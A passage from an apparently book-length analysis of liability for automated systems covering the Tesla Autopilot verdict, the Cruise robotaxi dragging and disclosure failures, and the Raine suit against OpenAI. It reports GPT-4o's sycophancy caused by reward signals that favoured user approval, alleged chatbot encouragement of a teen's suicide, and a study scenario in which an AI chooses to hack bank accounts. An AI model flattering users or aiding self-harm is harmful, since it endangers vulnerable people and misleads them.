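McGee had a history of such lapses. If a driver kept ignoring warnings to pay attention, the car disabled Autosteer for the rest of the trip, which was known as a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in his first three months of owning the car. He often got Autosteer back by pulling over and shifting into park and then into drive. On the night of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

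### What each side said caused it

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed two of the four claims beforehand. The remaining claims were that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by the defence law firm WSHB.

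Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Evidence of what drivers believed about Autopilot therefore mattered for this test. The risk-utility test requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so evidence of what other carmakers had built was relevant to it.

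*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, lists three safeguards that the plaintiffs said were missing: a geofence, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. A geofence is software that disables a feature in places it was not designed for. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Cadillac already blocked its rival system on unsuitable roads, and the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee drove this road every week, knew the stop sign was there, and had braked to a stop there himself dozens of times.

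Tesla's car measured attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. McGee kept one hand there while he searched for the phone with the other, and the car detected that hand continuously for the last 20 seconds before the crash. Tesla presented this as proof that he was in control, but it is at least as good evidence that a hand on the wheel is a poor guide to where a driver is looking.

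Tesla had the stronger case on braking. It had designed its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and argued that a car that also braked for objects elsewhere would often brake unnecessarily. Uber's engineers had added their one-second pause because of the same concern. Tesla tested top-rated 2019 cars and found that none would have avoided the collision. Alan Moore, an engineering witness for the plaintiffs, replied that the Model S had detected the obstacles. He said that if it had braked or sounded an alarm then, the car or McGee could have avoided the crash or at least made the impact much slower.

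The plaintiffs also blamed the name "Autopilot". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose investigation led Tesla to recall the software after the crash, found the name misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". Other carmakers preferred words like "assist". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted that by the following year, at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe. But there was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's claims, and the plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that she had no data showing that the name confused drivers. In a Tesla survey of 675 drivers in Germany, 47 (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself.

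McGee was not one of that 7 per cent. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at stop signs was his job, but also that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. Those beliefs are compatible, and the second would make reaching for a phone seem less dangerous. So there is fairly good evidence that he trusted the car too much, but little evidence that the name "Autopilot" was the reason.

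The plaintiffs could not show that McGee would have left the phone alone in an ordinary car, and both their experts admitted that he might not have. Tesla argued that he was therefore the sole cause. Bloom disagreed and sent the case to trial. Under Florida law, a proximate cause need not be the only cause or even the main one, and the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's defects were a substantial factor. They did not have to rule out every other way the crash might have happened.

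### What 33 per cent is worth

The jury valued the harm at $129 million. According to Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash*, this consisted of $35 million for Benavides Leon's mother, $24 million for her father and $70 million for Angulo. Under comparative fault, Tesla pays only its own percentage:

- Benavides Leon's parents: 33 per cent of $59 million, or $19.47 million
- Angulo: 33 per cent of $70 million, or $23.1 million
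- total compensatory damages from Tesla: $42.57 million

Each percentage point of fault was worth $1.29 million. McGee's 67% share came to $86.43 million, but he would not pay it because he was not a defendant (Reuters, 2025). The plaintiffs keep whatever he paid them in the settlement.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The fault percentages do not reduce the punitive damages, so Tesla owes $242.57 million in all, or 74 per cent of the $329 million awarded, although it had a third of the fault. Autoblog reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

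On 20 February 2026 the court released Bloom's decision refusing to overturn the verdict. Bloom wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026.

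The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, points out in its brief that the plaintiffs tried the case purely under strict liability, which did not require them to prove that Tesla was careless. Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, partly because the system met industry standards. But plaintiffs can still prove fault in a strict-liability case, and the foundation accepts that Florida courts have sometimes allowed punitive damages in such cases. McGee's 23 recorded strikeouts could support punitive damages, since they suggest that Tesla could have known its warnings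 were not working on this driver.

If the appeal judges keep some punitive damages, they may have to decide which compensatory figure to measure them against. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the US Constitution may require a lower ratio. Tesla says the judges should use the $42.57 million it owes in compensatory damages, which makes the ratio 4.7 to 1. If they used the full $129 million, the ratio would be 1.6 to 1, within the state's cap. The jury's decision to assign Tesla 33 per cent of the fault could therefore limit the punitive damages as well as the compensation.

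| Possible outcome | Compensatory ($m) | Punitive ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages cut to equal Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| Harm revalued at $69 million, punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 22.77 | 22.77 | 45.54 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
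| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla and its supporters also warn that the verdict will discourage carmakers from adding safety features, because juries may respond to each new feature by asking why there were not more. The worry is fair for the braking theory, which would penalise Tesla for lacking something that apparently no 2019 car had. It is weaker for the geofence, since a carmaker could avoid that liability by limiting its driver-assistance system to the roads named in the manual.

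### Why causes do not add up to 100 per cent

A court has to divide fault into shares because it is dividing one sum of money, but causes need not divide this way. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern base a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome on the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If that number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1).

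Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

The plaintiffs argued that braking by either McGee or the car would have prevented the crash. If so, since the car did not brake, the crash depended on McGee's failure to brake. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and he scores 1. By the same reasoning, the car's failure to brake also scores 1, and the scores sum to 2, or 200 per cent. With the two fires that reach a house together, each becomes decisive only if the other is removed, so k is 1, each fire scores 1/2, and the total is 1. The totals differ because the crash required both failures, while either fire alone would have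 burned down the house.

On the plaintiffs' account, fixing either failure would have prevented the whole crash, so the jury's 33 per cent cannot mean that Autopilot caused a third of it. Adding another cause does not lower the scores of the others either. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, so perhaps a better-marked junction would also have saved Benavides Leon. If so, the junction also scores 1, and McGee's score does not change. But if the jury had given the road authority 20 per cent of the fault, McGee's or Tesla's percentage would have had to fall, although neither had behaved any better.

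The percentages make more sense as a comparison of how far each party fell short of what it should have done. Even that comparison is awkward here, because the jury had to weigh a man's carelessness against a product's defects. Tesla's motion argued that McGee's share should have been "much closer to 100% than 67%". No measurement could show whether Tesla is right, and a court can ask only whether the jury's figure goes against the manifest weight of the evidence.

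Chockler and Halpern's formula cannot replace the jury, though, because it does not measure whether a failure was reckless or excusable. McGee would score 1 even if he had fainted at the wheel. Someone must also choose the list of possible changes before applying the formula, and Tesla complained that braking for a vehicle parked off the road did not belong on the list for a 2019 car. To account for what people knew, Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which averages the responsibility score over the situations a person thought possible beforehand. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman who fired the bullet scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but all ten score 1/10 for blame.

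### How people judge cause and blame

Jurors have no such formula, and psychologists have studied how they might assign blame without one. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), described imaginary crashes in which a car with a primary and a secondary driver, each either human or machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that federal rules might regulate it better.

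In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery reports a similar pattern when a machine hands control to a person just before something goes wrong. One experiment involved a partly automated car and another a racially biased algorithm that advised on bail. In both, people eligible for jury service assigned most of the fault to the human, even when the human had little chance of performing well. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias", and it is one way a jury could come to create a moral crumple zone.

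Other experiments point the other way. In the most recent, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user and an AI system whose combined actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. In their first study, 50 people read that the user had asked the AI to make money and that the AI had chosen to do it by hacking. They rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause and the user at 42. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

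| Who decided what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales, and the average causal ratings sum to well over 100 in every row. People do not divide causation into shares when they are not required to. In this respect, their ratings are closer to Chockler and Halpern's account than to a verdict form, which requires shares that total 100 percent.

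In the top row, participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause of the loss and 39 points higher for blame. Yet their estimates of how likely the theft would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly, so the loss seemed to depend on both about equally. Carro and Lagnado think participants rated the user higher because they saw the AI as a tool under the user's control. When the researchers reversed the roles, participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause, even where human and AI did the same thing. In another study, they added the AI's developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as a strong cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. Bank fraud is very different from a car crash, but this last result suggests why it helps a plaintiff to keep the jury's attention on the company that made the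 machine.

### Moral judgment in proximate cause

Legal scholars have long argued over whether judges and juries can find proximate cause without making a moral judgment. Avery describes formalists, who treat proximate cause as an objective fact, and realists, who think calling someone the proximate cause largely means holding them responsible. If the realists are right, some moral judgment belongs in that finding, but not in the earlier finding of factual cause, which asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. But Avery found the same bias whether the question was about blame, proximate cause or factual cause, and participants assigned more fault to whoever they saw as more capable of moral choice. Most people think a machine has little or no such capacity, so a jury that starts from its moral reaction may underrate the machine as a cause.

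The Miami verdict only partly fits this. McGee got the larger share of the blame, 67 per cent, as Awad's and Avery's experiments would predict, but he had been speeding with his eyes off the road, which could justify that figure without any bias. Tesla still lost, although a jury had found it blameless in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, described in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The driver in that crash had been drinking, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. Sympathy for them may have affected the Miami result, but so may the evidence, which differed between the two cases.

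Moral judgment can also count against the company. The plaintiffs called three witnesses solely about Tesla's handling of the car's data after the crash and suggested a cover-up. Tesla says that Bloom had already found no bad faith, and that this evidence, along with Musk's statements, turned the jury against it. Cummings said in a podcast interview, which Tesla attached to its motion, that she thought the jurors had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not have caused it, but the same jurors decided causation, fault and punishment. If they thought worse of Tesla for hiding evidence, they may also have been more willing to see Autopilot as a cause.

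Judges can exclude evidence when its risk of prejudicing the jury far outweighs its value as proof, and they can tell jurors what each question covers. Avery tested a remedy for the opposite bias, against the human operator, by teaching participants how poorly people perform when a machine hands them control. This seemed to correct part of the bias.

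## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise told its regulators about the collision but not about the dragging, and every fine it later paid was for poor disclosure. Its conduct after the crash became the main offence, whereas in the Miami case evidence about what Tesla did after the crash may have influenced the verdict on the crash itself.

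Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse how the car had behaved and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators and the press. Cruise (2024) published both analyses in a single document that January, with some technical passages blacked out.

### From the first impact to the dragging

At 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a Nissan in the next lane set off when a red light on Market Street turned green. A woman then stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

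The robotaxi's software was tracking both the Nissan and the woman, and the paths it predicted were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for collisions between other road users, so the car did not slow down. The woman tumbled over the Nissan and landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. By then the software was losing track of her and detected only that something was in the road ahead. It sent the brake command a quarter of a second before contact, which slowed the car from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after it first touched her.

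The software then used its latest tracking data to determine which part of the car had been hit. These data were poor because the woman was lying too low and too close for the car's laser sensors to detect more than one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car at the time of impact. After a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but its response to a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not detect this because its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the car set off again after a twentieth of a second at rest.

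The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only because her body obstructed it, causing one wheel to turn at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent concluded that the car dragged the pedestrian mainly because its software misclassified the collision, and that the bad tracking data and the map error contributed. It found no hardware failure or software fault, which puts the incident in the same class as Leveson's chemical reactor accident.

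Exponent did not review Cruise's safety systems and culture, which were outside its remit, and Quinn Emanuel left safety to the engineers. The published document therefore does not explain why Cruise let a car drive off by itself right after hitting something, or who approved that. The NTSB had asked this sort of question about Uber.

### The reply that a human driver started it

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. When Cruise announced the findings, it said that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts Quinn Emanuel's statement as "narrowly true". But he objects that robotaxis will keep encountering problems that others cause, and have to respond reasonably to nearly all of them.

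Exponent's own figures cast doubt on "unavoidably". Exponent says in its summary that the robotaxi might have hit the woman even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Yet it also calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had been commanded to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, which was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because there were only 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, and Exponent allowed two to three seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to stop. But companies promote robotaxis partly on their faster reactions, so Koopman thinks it fair to ask why this one was slow.

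Koopman also starts the chain of events earlier, when the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing in front of it. The software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If she had seen the Nissan coming and run back, the robotaxi could have hit her without anyone else driving badly. It is not hard to foresee a car throwing a pedestrian into the next lane, although Cruise employees called the actual sequence an "insane hypothetical".

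The reply about the human driver is reasonable for the first impact, if a careful human is the standard, but not for the dragging. The Nissan's driver was a but-for cause of the dragging too, but so was the robotaxi's movement after the impact, and Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human would have got out to look. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, points out that the car had requested help from remote staff in Arizona but did not wait for them. They were connected within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed the immediate pull-over because the city kept complaining about robotaxis blocking traffic, although Exponent gives no such reason. If so, Cruise yielded to the same pressure as the makers of the invented delivery robot.

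### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood leading to the car, but the lawyers found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee understood that night that the car had dragged the pedestrian, though many did by the next morning.

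| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells the company's crisis channel, with 77 employees in it, that the car moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to amend the public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) without mentioning it |
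| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its driverless permits, without mentioning it |
| 12:40 p.m. | Senior leaders see the engineers' analysis and decline to ground the fleet |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report with NHTSA, which omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City officials watch the full video, notice the movement and ask about it |

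Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at the briefings, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Notes from the preparatory meeting for NHTSA record the deputy general counsel calling the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But the engineer showing the video had a poor internet connection at home. According to at least two people at the NHTSA briefing, he also paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody asked about the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't bring it up.

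Accounts still differ on how much of the video the DMV saw. Several Cruise employees remember the whole video playing at least once. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee who attended agrees. A search of the engineer's computer did not resolve the question. Quinn Emanuel sided with the majority of Cruise's witnesses, but it had not interviewed anyone from the DMV. It also thought the disagreement didn't matter, because Cruise should have described the dragging in words. Two interviewees had heard that a colleague came out of the briefing relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed.

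Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. Into the afternoon, its staff were still saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, although it had stopped for only a twentieth of a second.

Cruise's written reports were worse, because a bad connection could not explain why they left out the dragging. Federal rules on reporting crashes required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had left the reporting to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. A lawyer who did know suggested changes to his draft but did not add it. The ten-day update repeated the account, and Cruise did not add the dragging to its crash reports until 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for it.

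Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's leaders had become fixated on early news stories that blamed the robotaxi alone. Their complaint was fair, because the fire department's statement had not mentioned the Nissan, but they focused on correcting that error and neglected everything else. The chief legal officer and the vice president for government affairs said they went into briefings without knowing about the dragging. Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, thinks Cruise behaved normally for a technology company and was probably more open than most large ones. That may be right, but Cruise, unlike most technology companies, needed a safety regulator's permission to operate.

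The lawyers also concluded that the evidence so far did not show an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to something close to the opposite. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise was criminally charged with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". The two are hard to reconcile. The lawyers were investigating their own client and relied largely on its employees' recollections. But Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the false report, which makes it less likely that it meant to hide something. Because Cruise settled the charge, no court tested the evidence of intent.

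### Penalties for disclosure

| Date | Authority | Action | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Driving and disclosure |
| November 2023 | NHTSA | Published Cruise's recall of 950 cars | Driving |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine | Disclosure |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty | Disclosure |
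| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine | Disclosure |

The fines total just over $2.1 million. The smallest came from the commission that regulates paid rides, which had accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information and misleading the public about the company's dealings with it (SFist (2024)). NHTSA's *Consent Order* also requires Cruise to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. The criminal fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal (2024)). Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to the terms. Officials gave Cruise credit for its prompt internal investigation and its cooperation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

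The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines, and it was the only penalty based on both safety and disclosure. The DMV said that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved and that the company had failed to disclose the pull-over. Koopman thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to being duped than to the crash. The timing fits, since the DMV knew about the collision within hours but suspended the permits three weeks later, after learning what Cruise had left out. But the DMV might still have suspended them if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day.

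The woman will reportedly receive a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million for the injury itself. As in the Uber case, the settlement meant that no court decided how much of the harm was the company's fault.

Regulators probably concentrated on disclosure because a failure to disclose was much easier to prove. Uber had faced few rules in Arizona, but NHTSA had told Cruise in writing what a crash report must contain, so the agency could establish the omission by reading the report. Apparently no rule was as specific about what a robotaxi must do after running somebody over. The omissions did not hurt the woman, as an engineer might point out, but they helped Cruise keep its cars on the road for another three weeks with the software that had dragged her.

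### Candour and average safety

NBC Bay Area's *Cruise admits to filing false report* quotes a federal investigator who said the agreement held Cruise accountable for its "lack of candor" in a regulatory matter. The moral duty to be candid extends beyond regulators. Porter and colleagues say it is fair to ask an answerable party for its reasons, but nobody can ask why a car drove off with a woman underneath it without knowing that it did. She had the strongest claim to that information, which distinguished an impact that a careful human driver might not have avoided from an injury that a careful driver would not have caused. Everyone else who crossed the street in front of a Cruise car also had a claim to it, because they ran the same risk.

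Cruise's head of communications maintained that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". This may be legally correct, and companies can have decent reasons for withholding a video of somebody's injuries. But Cruise could have withheld the video and still told reporters about the dragging, and it instead let them publish a false account. Forbes published the first public report of the dragging on 6 October, after hearing about it from a local politician and asking Cruise, which did not answer.

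The company also argued from averages. When the engineers asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Their argument is a serious one, because if robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, grounding them sends passengers back to more dangerous cars and more people will get hurt.

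That is a good reason to license robotaxis if the premise is true, but Cruise could not yet show that it was. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so five million miles are too few to show much about the worst injuries. The argument also compares robotaxis with no robotaxis, whereas the engineers proposed grounding them only until a known flaw was fixed. Even with a good average, Cruise owed the injured person an explanation, just as a hospital with an excellent record owes one to a patient who got the wrong drug. And nobody can calculate the average unless companies report their crashes honestly, so Cruise was undermining the evidence it relied on.

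### After the recall

Within a month, Cruise had a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the collision. It described the update in its recall notice of 2 November and promised to install it before any driverless car went back on the road. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety officer or a senior engineer approve every future crash report. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24 per cent. General Motors, which had let Cruise run largely independently, became "intimately hands-on", according to Fortune (2024).

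In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The crash was not the only cause, but Cruise lost its permits and most of its leaders afterwards, which badly set back its efforts to compete with Waymo.

Koopman concludes from the pull-over that after any collision that may have involved a person, the car should stay where it is until a human has checked. This is the most useful lesson for other operators. The rule would have prevented the dragging on 2 October even though the car's tracking, collision detection and map were all wrong. The drawback is that the stopped car blocks a lane for a few minutes.

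## The death of Adam Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has yet tested the evidence. The two sides disagree about whether the AI system caused the harm at all, because ChatGPT produced only words and Adam carried out the final act himself. In the three car crashes, by contrast, nobody doubted that a vehicle had injured the victim.

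### OpenAI's explanations

Three weeks after Adam died, and before his parents sued, OpenAI published a postmortem on a related problem, sycophancy in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. An update it released on 24 and 25 April had made the model noticeably more likely to flatter users and to endorse their doubts, anger and impulses.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which several reward signals score the model's responses and high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured agreeable responses because users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

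| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought that the model "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

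This candid postmortem covers the middle of Leveson's three levels, the conditions that led directly to the failure, such as the missing test and a launch process in which good figures outweighed experts' doubts. It does not reach the top level, because it does not explain why OpenAI's staff, who had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while", still had no test for it, or whether competition had hurried the launch. The faulty update cannot explain Adam's death either, because OpenAI released it about two weeks afterwards. He had probably been using the version that OpenAI later restored as the safer one.

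OpenAI's second explanation, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), appeared on 26 August, the day the Raines sued. It refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer its training should have prevented. It also acknowledged that its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

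The Raines cite test results that support the first point. According to their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on OpenAI's single-prompt self-harm tests, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a perfect score on single prompts was poor evidence of how the model would behave when people talked to it for hours.

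But the Raines call the weakening of safeguards a "distraction". In their view, the main failure was a series of deliberate changes to the rules OpenAI writes for its models.

| Date | OpenAI's written rules on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
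| February 2025 | Do not encourage or enable it, take "extra care", and never quit the conversation; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the chatbot's training became less effective during long conversations, OpenAI needed to prevent that. If the chatbot was following its rules, OpenAI needed different rules, as the owners of Leveson's chemical reactor did.

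Neither explanation is complete. The wording of the 2022 rule was narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines describe. The 2025 rules still forbade encouraging self-harm, so the replies the Raines quote would have broken them, which suggests that some safeguard failed. But weakening over time cannot explain the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. By telling the model never to quit, OpenAI also gave up a safeguard that did not depend on the quality of the model's replies. Koopman's rule that robotaxis stay put after a collision has that advantage.

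The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If so, the classifiers worked, and the larger problem was that nothing happened in response. In its August post, OpenAI describes human reviewers for users who seem likely to harm others, but mentions none for users who may harm themselves. The company did not refer users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy. It does not discuss the changes to the rules in either of its posts.

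### Defective design and missing warnings

The Raines' main claims are that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They bring each claim under both strict liability and negligence.

California's two tests for a design defect resemble those the Miami court applied to Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, the Raines argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then encourage self-harm, or its safety features to weaken in normal use. The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. In California, once the plaintiffs have shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The court can consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost.

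The Raines propose several safer designs, including the old refusal rule, age verification, parental controls, and an automatic end to dangerous conversations. They point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. Most of the proposed designs were clearly feasible, and OpenAI introduced parental controls within about a month of the suit. It is harder to judge what users would have lost. A user loses very little when ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a song, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person might cut them off from the only listener they have at that moment. Passing the conversation to a trained human would avoid this problem but cost more.

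Under strict liability, the failure-to-warn claim depends on whether the danger was known or knowable when OpenAI distributed the product. The Raines say that with adequate warnings they could have prevented or monitored Adam's use. OpenAI wrote in August that it had learned "over time" about the weakening of safeguards, so it had evidently known for a while. The Raines will have to establish from its internal documents whether it knew before April.

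To prove negligence, the Raines must show that OpenAI fell below the standard of a reasonable company. They allege that Altman cut months of safety testing and overruled the safety team's objections to release GPT-4o sooner. They also allege conscious disregard for the safety of minors, which, if proven, would allow punitive damages.

### Whether a chatbot is a product and its output speech

Before a jury can consider any of this, a judge may have to decide whether product liability law covers a chatbot and whether the constitutional protection of free speech blocks the claims. The leading decision on both questions comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, soon after he turned 14, and later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer and Google, which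 had helped build the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems.

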